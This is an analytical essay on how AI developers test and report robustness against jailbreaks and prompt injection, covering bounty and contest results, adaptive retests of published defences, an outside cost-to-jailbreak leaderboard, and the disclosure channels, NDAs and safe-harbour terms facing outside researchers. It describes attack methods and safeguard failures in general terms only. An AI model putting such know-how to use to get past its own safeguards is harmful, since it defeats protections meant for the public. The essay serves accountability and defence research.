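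Willison (2025) objected to the aim of finding a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. He was right that "no universal jailbreak" can hide many partial successes. Attackers got past the safeguards on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in four. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs nearly all the answers. If each of ten steps independently had a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer, the attacker would get all ten about 0.6 per cent of the time. But the steps may not be independent, and someone with partial answers can look for the rest elsewhere. The paper is much more useful for including the partial results, because they help readers judge how much protection the safeguards provide.

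The researchers also think the partial successes look worse than they were. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, which rewarded technical detail even when it was of little use to someone trying to make a weapon. But participants got paid once their answers reached half the unrestricted level of detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

The biggest risk is that a hurried reader will combine two of the paper's headline results and conclude that one system achieved both. The prototype that withstood the bounty refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product. The improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the bounty hunters never attacked it, and the evidence for it came from automated tests on chemical-weapons questions. Sharma and colleagues disclose the difference in the abstract,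 where they attribute the 3,000 hours to an "early" system and the low refusal rate to "enhanced" classifiers.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It had already warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Then four entrants did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that announced the research, gives totals of 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours. The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

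These results can be described in very different ways. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours sounds like a strong defence. Four winners among 339 participants is 1.2 per cent, and four among 300,000 interactions is about one in 75,000. If the test is whether the public could break the system within a week, it failed. The figure of 339 is also a doubtful denominator, because Anthropic's chart shows that many people passing the first question, so the count seems to leave out those who never did.

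The definition of "universal" also affects the result. Anthropic judged one of the other winning jailbreaks borderline and two not universal under the contest's rules, although those entrants also got detailed answers to all eight questions. A novice could reuse one method more easily than several, so the distinction matters if someone wants to pass the jailbreak on, but it matters less if the person who found it plans to misuse the answers themselves. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Under that looser definition, a method that worked on seven of the eight questions would have counted, and Anthropic might have had to announce more than one universal jailbreak.

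The results of the bounty and the demonstration could be consistent. Suppose the prototype was exactly as easy to break as the public version, and yielded one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average. A 3,000-hour bounty would then have had about a 44 per cent chance of finding none, and a 4,720-hour bounty about a 28 per cent chance. One success is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the questions differed, as the classifiers probably did too. But the calculation shows that thousands of hours without a break are weaker evidence of robustness than they sound.

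Anthropic reported the outcome well. Three days after the demonstration ended, it added the result to the page that had announced the research, and it later named the winners. It disclosed that its automated grader had refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions and that 0.26 per cent would have had different outcomes on a second run. It argued, reasonably, that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants got instant grading and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. However, the page's opening summary still describes only the prototype's success and the improved version's automated results, so someone who reads no further will miss the jailbreak.

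*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic et al., 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on a successor that refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an undefended model would give. That claim would still be true if a jailbreak got full answers to seven of them, so readers should look for partial successes here too.

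### Twelve defences, retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that developers' own tests overstate robustness. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting its methods to each one. The attacks had a success rate above 90 per cent against most of the defences. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported rates near zero.

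Much of the gap came from the kind of attack used. In one public benchmark for prompt injection, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against two of the defences, while an automated search that kept adjusting its attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. The researchers also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they faced, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. A developer who had run only the fixed tests could have published the 1 per cent figure in good faith.

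Some of the original evaluations were honest and careful by the standards of their field. Nasr and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks on language models take substantial resources and are hard to automate, and that skilled people still often outperform the automated methods. This gives labs a reason to use fixed tests for routine checks during training, but it doesn't justify presenting the results as the chance that a real attacker would succeed.

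The retests also have limits. The team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work and assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how many resources that would take. It also tested each defence alone, whereas large labs combine several. A defence that fails under heavy attack may still deter amateurs or give a lab time to notice the attacker and close the account. A developer could fairly claim those benefits if it measured the resources an attack requires or how long detection takes.

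### What the companies' reports tell readers

A system card should give readers enough information to check these points, but its summary often compares the model with an earlier one instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. This doesn't rule out that testers found one at the next level down on the company's scale. Three weeks later, Anthropic described the cyber safeguards of Opus 5.5 as "comparably robust" to Fable 5.1's. In November it released Fable 5.2 and said its safeguards were as robust as Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls them "strong".

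Relative claims are useful to a customer who already knows how robust the earlier model was, but they can also hide a slow decline. If a lab calls two models comparable whenever the newer one's attack success rate is no more than a fifth higher, five successive releases could raise the rate to almost two and a half times its original level without the lab ever announcing a weaker model. There is no evidence that this has happened at Anthropic, but readers would need absolute figures for each release to rule it out.

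Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a larger fall in cybersecurity than in biology. This helps users if the extra requests getting through are harmless, but the number would also fall if the new classifier missed more attacks. The improvement is therefore only as believable as the separate claim that robustness hasn't changed.

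thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about the biology tests in the new card. The scores keep rising slightly with each model, and Anthropic keeps concluding that it hasn't crossed the next threshold, but readers aren't told what score would have changed its mind. The same goes for attacks. A lab that states before testing what success rate would delay a release can't easily explain away a bad result afterwards.

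In 2025 several other companies had a more basic problem, with safety reports that were late or, according to critics, lacked detail. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes how Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a system card and had still not published one by 9 April. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on its major models, including the results of adversarial testing. A spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing it, and critics found Meta's safety report on Llama 4 too short and lacking in detail. Nasr and colleagues also list 2025 publications by Meta's Llama team and xAI, the maker of Grok, among those that relied on fixed sets of known attack prompts.

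| Developer and document | What readers learned | What that left open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card (September 2026) | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Whether testers found less severe ones | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card (September 2026) | Cyber safeguards comparable to Fable 5.1's; prompt-injection results similar to or better than Opus 5's | The rates behind both comparisons | Anthropic |
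| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 release (November 2026) | Safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's, with about 55% fewer blocks | Whether any of the missing blocks would have stopped attacks | Help Net Security |
| OpenAI, Deep Research card (early 2025) | Test results, weeks after release | What early users were exposed to | Nolan and Kahn |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | That the company had tested the model | All results, for at least the first week or so | Nolan and Kahn |
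| Meta, Llama 4 report (spring 2025) | Some safety information | Much of the detail, according to critics | Nolan and Kahn |
| Meta's Llama team and xAI, 2025 publications | Performance against known attack prompts | Performance against attackers who adapt | Nasr and colleagues |

The Anthropic rows describe headline claims, but the body of a system card can contain figures that its summary leaves out. The 2025 rows don't show how OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI report attacks today, so the table can't be used to rank the five companies. It does show that a company can fall short by publishing late or testing too gently, as well as by leaving numbers out.

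Publishing a card even a few weeks late does harm, because customers choose a model and build products on it in the first weeks after release, and journalists write most of their coverage then. A bad result published later gets less attention and affects fewer customers' decisions. California's SB 53 should at least make missing cards rarer.

### Comparisons by outsiders

An outside tester can run the same attacks on every company's model, which no system card does. For its leaderboard, published on 29 July 2026, FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into their components, built a tool to recombine them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then estimated what an attacker using the tool would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak:

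| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one covering every subject tested; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |

The cost of a successful attack is easier to interpret than a success rate because it already accounts for the number of attempts. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries is a serious problem if each try costs a cent, but much less serious if each costs $50 and risks a ban. Cost is also still a useful measure if most defences can eventually be broken, as Nasr and colleagues' results suggest.

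The $14,000 figure is a lower limit. It doesn't rule out undiscovered attacks, just as 300 clean trials don't rule out a true rate of 1 per cent. FAR.AI found no successful attack on the two strongest models within its attack budget, but it doesn't claim that they are secure. It modelled a low-effort attacker, deliberately held some attacks back, and warns that an expert could probably find many more that work. The figures for the weaker models may also be too high, since an expert might break them for less.

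The ranking could also change if developers trained their models against the published techniques. A model might then become very expensive to break with FAR.AI's tool but stay cheap to break in other ways, making the leaderboard another fixed test. FAR.AI says it will keep updating its attacks, but it will need to do so faster than labs learn to block them.

FAR.AI describes itself as an independent non-profit, but it doesn't say in its announcement of the leaderboard who funded the work. It also has working relationships with companies it assesses. Cunningham and colleagues thank it for red-teaming versions of Anthropic's newer classifiers, and one of Anthropic's models finished in the top group. These ties don't make the ranking suspect, since a tester who knows a defence well may be better at breaking it, and OpenAI's model did equally well. But FAR.AI could reassure readers by listing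 its funders and any payments from the four companies beside the results. Gray Swan, a security company, could do the same when it compares the labs' models, since Anthropic thanks it for red-teaming early prototypes of its classifiers.

Outsiders usually can't see account bans, monitoring or how a lab responds once it notices an attack, so they may underestimate a company's defences as a whole. They are still better placed than the labs to show a gap as large as the one between $58 and $14,000, which is too large for any plausible disagreement over methods to eliminate.

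### Signs of an underplayed result

Any one of these can have an innocent explanation, but a reader who finds several in the same report should assume the model is easier to attack than the headline suggests.

- The lab gives a percentage without the number of attempts per request, or counts single attempts at a product that lets users keep trying.
- It announces that nobody found a universal jailbreak, but doesn't define "universal" or report partial successes.
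- It cites hours of testing without the number of testers, their access or their experience.
- It used only fixed attacks, particularly public ones.
- The impressive robustness figure and the low refusal rate come from different versions of the system.
- The same model, or a close relative, both filtered the replies and judged them, and no person checked a sample.
- The lab compares the model only with its own previous one and gives no absolute rate for either.
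- A test that appeared in the last system card has vanished from this one, or the card came out after the model did.

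## When outsiders find the attack

Researchers at Amazon, investigators at the GAO and testers at FAR.AI have got past the safeguards of models they didn't build. Outsiders like these can't order a fix or search the lab's logs to see whether somebody else is using the same method. They depend on the lab to take their report, judge it fairly and eventually let them talk about it.

Suppose a graduate student in biology finds a wording that gets two companies' chatbots to answer questions about dangerous pathogens, which both normally refuse. She wants both companies to block it and would like to write about it afterwards. She has to find a channel for reporting it, get accepted, sign terms, have the finding graded, wait for a fix and ask permission to publish, and her report can fail at any of these steps.

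### Finding a channel

Most companies set up their reporting channels for security bugs, and many don't count a jailbreak as one. Anthropic is among the more welcoming companies, but even its pages give different places to report a jailbreak. In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and asks people to email them to the company. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a different email address. The contact file on its website, meant to tell researchers where to report flaws, links to the form for ordinary security bugs. Anthropic also runs separate programmes for biology jailbreaks and for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

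The student has to do all this twice because two companies are affected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many of the researchers the team spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

### What 264 companies accept

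Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, measured how common this problem is. Using nine categories of AI product that the market-research firm Gartner tracks, they identified 264 companies, from makers of leading models to data-science firms. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in website contact files, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the company's own site. They collected 168 policies, some little more than an email address.

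They then searched the policies for AI-related terms, divided the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted these by theme. To test the method, two of them independently coded the same 100 units. They agreed strongly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Of the 264 companies, 96 (36 per cent) had no public way to report a flaw of any kind, and only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI risks. Companies that make models did better. About half of them mentioned AI, and only 8 per cent had no channel. But the policies that mentioned particular AI flaws treated them very differently:

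| Flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The figure for jailbreaks comes from only 11 policies, so it would rise to 45 per cent if two more of those companies accepted them. It is more telling that only three of the 264 companies publicly said they accept jailbreaks. The true number is probably higher, since ten companies run private programmes and others may accept AI flaws under general terms. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, for example, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, although its policy doesn't mention AI. The study covers policies only up to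 August 2025, before Anthropic opened its Fable 5 channel.

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that hurt them or their customers. Extracting a model takes the company's property, and reading another user's data harms a customer. A jailbreak usually harms people with no connection to the company, so the company has less commercial reason to pay for a report of one.

### Why they exclude jailbreaks

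The companies give other reasons. Eight told researchers that certain AI flaws had no demonstrable security impact, and seven said the behaviour was what they expected from a model. According to Piao and colleagues, Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair reason to ignore a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but not a jailbreak that makes it give the user instructions for a weapon.

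Five companies excluded flaws that nobody could reproduce reliably. Jailbreaks can be hard to reproduce because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works once in ten tries and an engineer tries it five times, the engineer has a 59 per cent chance of seeing only refusals. The student can reduce this risk by reporting how many times she tried the prompt and how often it worked, and the company can agree to repeat it as many times as she did.

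Two companies said they couldn't patch the flaws. One of them, OpenAI, said model security problems don't suit bug bounties because they are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. Google and its critics have the same dispute over fixability. But OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for weapons-related jailbreaks in separate programmes, so they evidently think a bounty can be useful even without a complete fix.

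The number of reports is probably a better reason for exclusion. Anyone can get a chatbot to say something objectionable, and a company that paid for every example would have little time left for serious ones. A severity threshold would solve most of this problem. Anthropic already uses one in its biology programme, which accepts only universal jailbreaks that produce detailed harmful answers.

### The terms at five labs

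Anthropic publishes most of its terms in full. The table's information on the other four companies, and on the terms of the Fable 5 channel, comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave and from policies that Piao and colleagues collected.

| Company | Where a jailbreak report can go | Pay | What the reporter may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weapons-related bounty, by application; a separate channel for other safety problems | In the bounty | Nothing from the bounty without consent |
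| Anthropic, biology | Bounty, by application | Up to $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they took part |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber | Programme open to anyone | None | The finding, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, other jailbreaks | Email | None stated | No terms specific to jailbreaks |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products | None | No programme terms |
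| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email to a safety address | None | No programme terms |
| Meta | No dedicated route; its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | None | No programme terms |

The last three companies leave a researcher freest in one respect, since she has signed no NDA that would stop her from publishing. But she may never find out whether anybody read her report, in which case she can't tell when it has become safe to publish. SpaceXAI, for instance, sent only an automatic reply to the jailbreak report that contained redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave got no acknowledgement through Google's feedback buttons.

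### Getting accepted and signing

The student's finding concerns biology, so at Anthropic she would apply to the programme described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Accepted applicants get a list of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of the company's latest model with its current classifiers. They can submit reports at any time, whereas some other bounties are open for only a month or two. The rewards have grown quickly since August 2024, when Anthropic's top award was $15,000. That month, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbots' answers.

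If Anthropic rejects her application, she can still email the jailbreak, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem at Anthropic when they say that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to disclose a weapons-related jailbreak. But an email comes with few guarantees. Anthropic's policy is to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it isn't clear that the promise covers them.

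If Anthropic accepts her, she must sign an NDA that forbids her to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent. She may then no longer be free to warn the company that makes the second chatbot. In its general bug bounty policy, Anthropic writes that researchers may report similar flaws to other organisations and that "we will never attempt to restrict such disclosures", but the published summary of the biology NDA has no such exception. She would do well to report to the second company before signing, or to get Anthropic's written permission.

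### Grading, waiting and asking

Anthropic uses an internal rubric to decide what an outside researcher's finding is worth, and it reserves "sole criteria and discretion". Labs that grade reports themselves have a motive to underrate them, and the researcher can't see the rubric or appeal the decision. She also can't check whether her jailbreak is new. The programme pays only for novel jailbreaks, so Anthropic could truthfully reject hers because somebody else reported the same one a week earlier. The programme's NDA would stop her from discussing it with that person.

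The researcher then waits for a fix. Anthropic promises in its general policies to act promptly but sets no deadline, and it asks researchers not to reveal a flaw until it confirms in writing that they may. The policies don't cover what happens if Anthropic never confirms.

Anthropic is stricter when it reports flaws in other people's software. Its policy is to aim to share details publicly with defenders after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, unless there is a compelling security reason not to. Anthropic need not set the same deadlines for jailbreaks of its own models, because a jailbreak may take longer to block than a software bug takes to patch, but it evidently considers deadlines useful when others have to fix the flaw.

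A researcher who dislikes these terms can post the jailbreak online. SecurityWeek reported that shortly after Fable 5's launch in June, Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of the model's answers about chemistry and explosives, along with what he said were its hidden standing instructions. Posts like these get attention quickly, but outsiders can't easily tell from them how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic publishes such instructions itself, so revealing them gives an attacker little. The danger of the chemistry and explosives answers depends on details that a screenshot may not show.

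### Whether the NDAs protect the public

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare the labs' NDAs with coordinated disclosure in software, where the embargo lasts a few months and researchers can privately warn others who are affected. The labs' agreements have no end date, so neither legislators nor customers can learn how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements do more for the labs' reputations than for public safety.

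They also think the terms drive good researchers away. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their work. One who was interested in taking part called signing an NDA "a lot to ask". Online comments are weak evidence, and nobody has published figures on how many researchers decline to sign.

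There is a good case for strict NDAs where the output itself is dangerous. In a biology bounty, outsiders try to extract the most harmful answers they can, and somebody grades the results. A successful participant ends up with a list of questions that specialists consider dangerous, detailed answers to them, and a payment that depends on how detailed and accurate those answers are. This could be more useful than the jailbreak to somebody planning a biological attack. The answers also stay dangerous after the lab fixes the jailbreak, whereas many of the flaws that a cyber jailbreak exposes become harmless once people patch their software. A blanket ban on disclosure is easier to obey than a rule that leaves each participant to decide which details are safe, because people who are good at jailbreaking models aren't necessarily experts in biosecurity.

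This argument justifies some of the difference between Anthropic's two programmes, a difference Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to outside pressure. A lab has good reason to check who joins a biology bounty and to bind them by contract. But the argument applies only to the questions, the answers, the marks and probably the prompts.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept secrecy for harmful outputs and full prompts. A lab could therefore settle most of the dispute by approving in advance a short statement that any participant may make, giving the date of the report, the grade and the number of days to a fix. The lab could also add the exceptions they want for warning governments and other affected labs. It would then have to explain only why a particular case needed more secrecy.

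### Safe harbour

To find the jailbreak, the student had to ask a chatbot for dangerous information many times, which breaks the company's usage rules. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for doing this in good faith. Piao and colleagues found some version of this promise in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of those that didn't.

Anthropic says it won't take legal action over research that follows its disclosure policy, but that policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, so the promise may not cover an outsider who finds an attack. Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith. The promise also mentions only legal action, so the company could still close the outsider's account.

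In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and others addressed both threats in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked companies for a legal safe harbour, which rules out lawsuits against good-faith researchers, and a technical one, which protects their accounts. Because attackers would also claim to be researchers, they proposed letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for people, or giving anyone with a suspended account a transparent appeal. Vouching would help our student more than a talented hobbyist with no institution. Both could appeal, but only after their accounts had been suspended.

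A company also can't promise immunity from prosecution. This matters most for child sexual abuse material, since possessing it, even as evidence, can be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems gave any guidance on the subject.

### Agreeing on what counts as a flaw

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a wider system in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). Developers would state in an extended model card what their model is meant to do, and anyone reporting a flaw would show that the model fell short. An independent panel would settle disputes. The student could then use the company's own words to argue that the model should have refused her questions, without having to prove that a jailbreak is a security bug. But a company could limit what counts as a flaw by promising less, much as it can write a vaguer framework under California's SB 53.

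*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, combined several of these ideas. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises the paper's proposals, which include a standard flaw report, flaw bounties and legal wording that developers could adopt to protect researchers. The standard report is the cheapest and easiest to start using, because researchers don't need a lab's permission.

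### FLARE-AI

Some of the same people built a tool for this purpose, FLARE-AI, and released it on 1 July 2026. They designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The form accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise the reporter fills in six required fields and any optional ones they choose.

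The tool then produces a report that computers can read and suggests everyone who should receive it. If our student named both chatbots, it would suggest both developers and the relevant coordinators and databases, and she would choose which of them to tell. This could save a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw can take a day or more.

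At launch, however, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it generated a report and a list of recipients, and the reporter had to send the report. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also warn that flaw reports could attract attackers, which is one reason the tool doesn't store the reports centrally.

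Sending an attack to many organisations carries a similar risk. Suppose the student sends her full prompt to 12 organisations, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it (both numbers are invented). The chance of at least one leak is about 22 per cent. She could reduce it by sending the prompt only to the two developers and one trusted coordinator, and sending everyone else a general description.

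CERT/CC could be that coordinator. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that its experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a public identification number, which makes the flaw harder for a company to forget. But FLARE-AI doesn't oblige a developer to read a report, fix anything or release a researcher from an NDA.

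### Who would run a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent, independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would take reports all year, check who was submitting them, grade the reports on one scale, and tell every affected lab and the relevant governments at the same time. The labs would have a limited period to fix the flaw, after which the researcher could publish with credit and collect a bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

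They would have the participating labs pay for the bounties. The cost shouldn't be an obstacle, since a hundred awards at Anthropic's top rate would come to $3.5 million a year, a tiny sum for the largest labs. How the labs pay matters more. If the clearinghouse charged a lab $100,000 for each confirmed jailbreak, a lab facing 20 reports could save $2 million by getting them all rejected. A fixed levy based on revenue would remove that incentive, although a large contributor could still threaten to leave. Public funding would avoid this, but labs might then trust the clearinghouse less with findings that could lead to export controls.

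Grading is harder to arrange than funding. The clearinghouse would need biologists and security specialists to judge dangerous answers, and a severity scale like Anthropic's would also require access to models without safeguards. The clearinghouse could start with what outsiders can measure, such as how many forbidden questions a jailbreak works on and how often, and then have specialists check the worst answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that, in the meantime, labs could grade reports themselves and an independent expert could hear appeals. A lab could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to count such cases in its published statistics.

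Labs that joined the clearinghouse would get reports they now miss and help from other labs with fixes. But a dated report from an independent body would be good evidence in court that a lab knew about a flaw, and if only the careful labs joined, only they would have published failures. For a similar problem, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that each lab announce it will adopt a shared severity scale if its competitors do. The same kind of promise could work for the clearinghouse. Legislators could help by treating participation as evidence of reasonable care.

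The plan to tell governments at the same time as the labs may be the hardest part to win support for. Labs that remember the Fable 5 suspension will want governments to hear about an attack only after the clearinghouse has graded the report. Governments will reply that they can't prepare for an attack they haven't heard about. One compromise would be to grade reports within a day or two and immediately warn officials about only the most severe.

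The clearinghouse doesn't have to wait for every lab to agree. If CERT/CC applied its 45-day rule for software flaws to jailbreaks reported through FLARE-AI, it would publish a flaw even if one company ignored the report, along with the responses of competitors that had answered.
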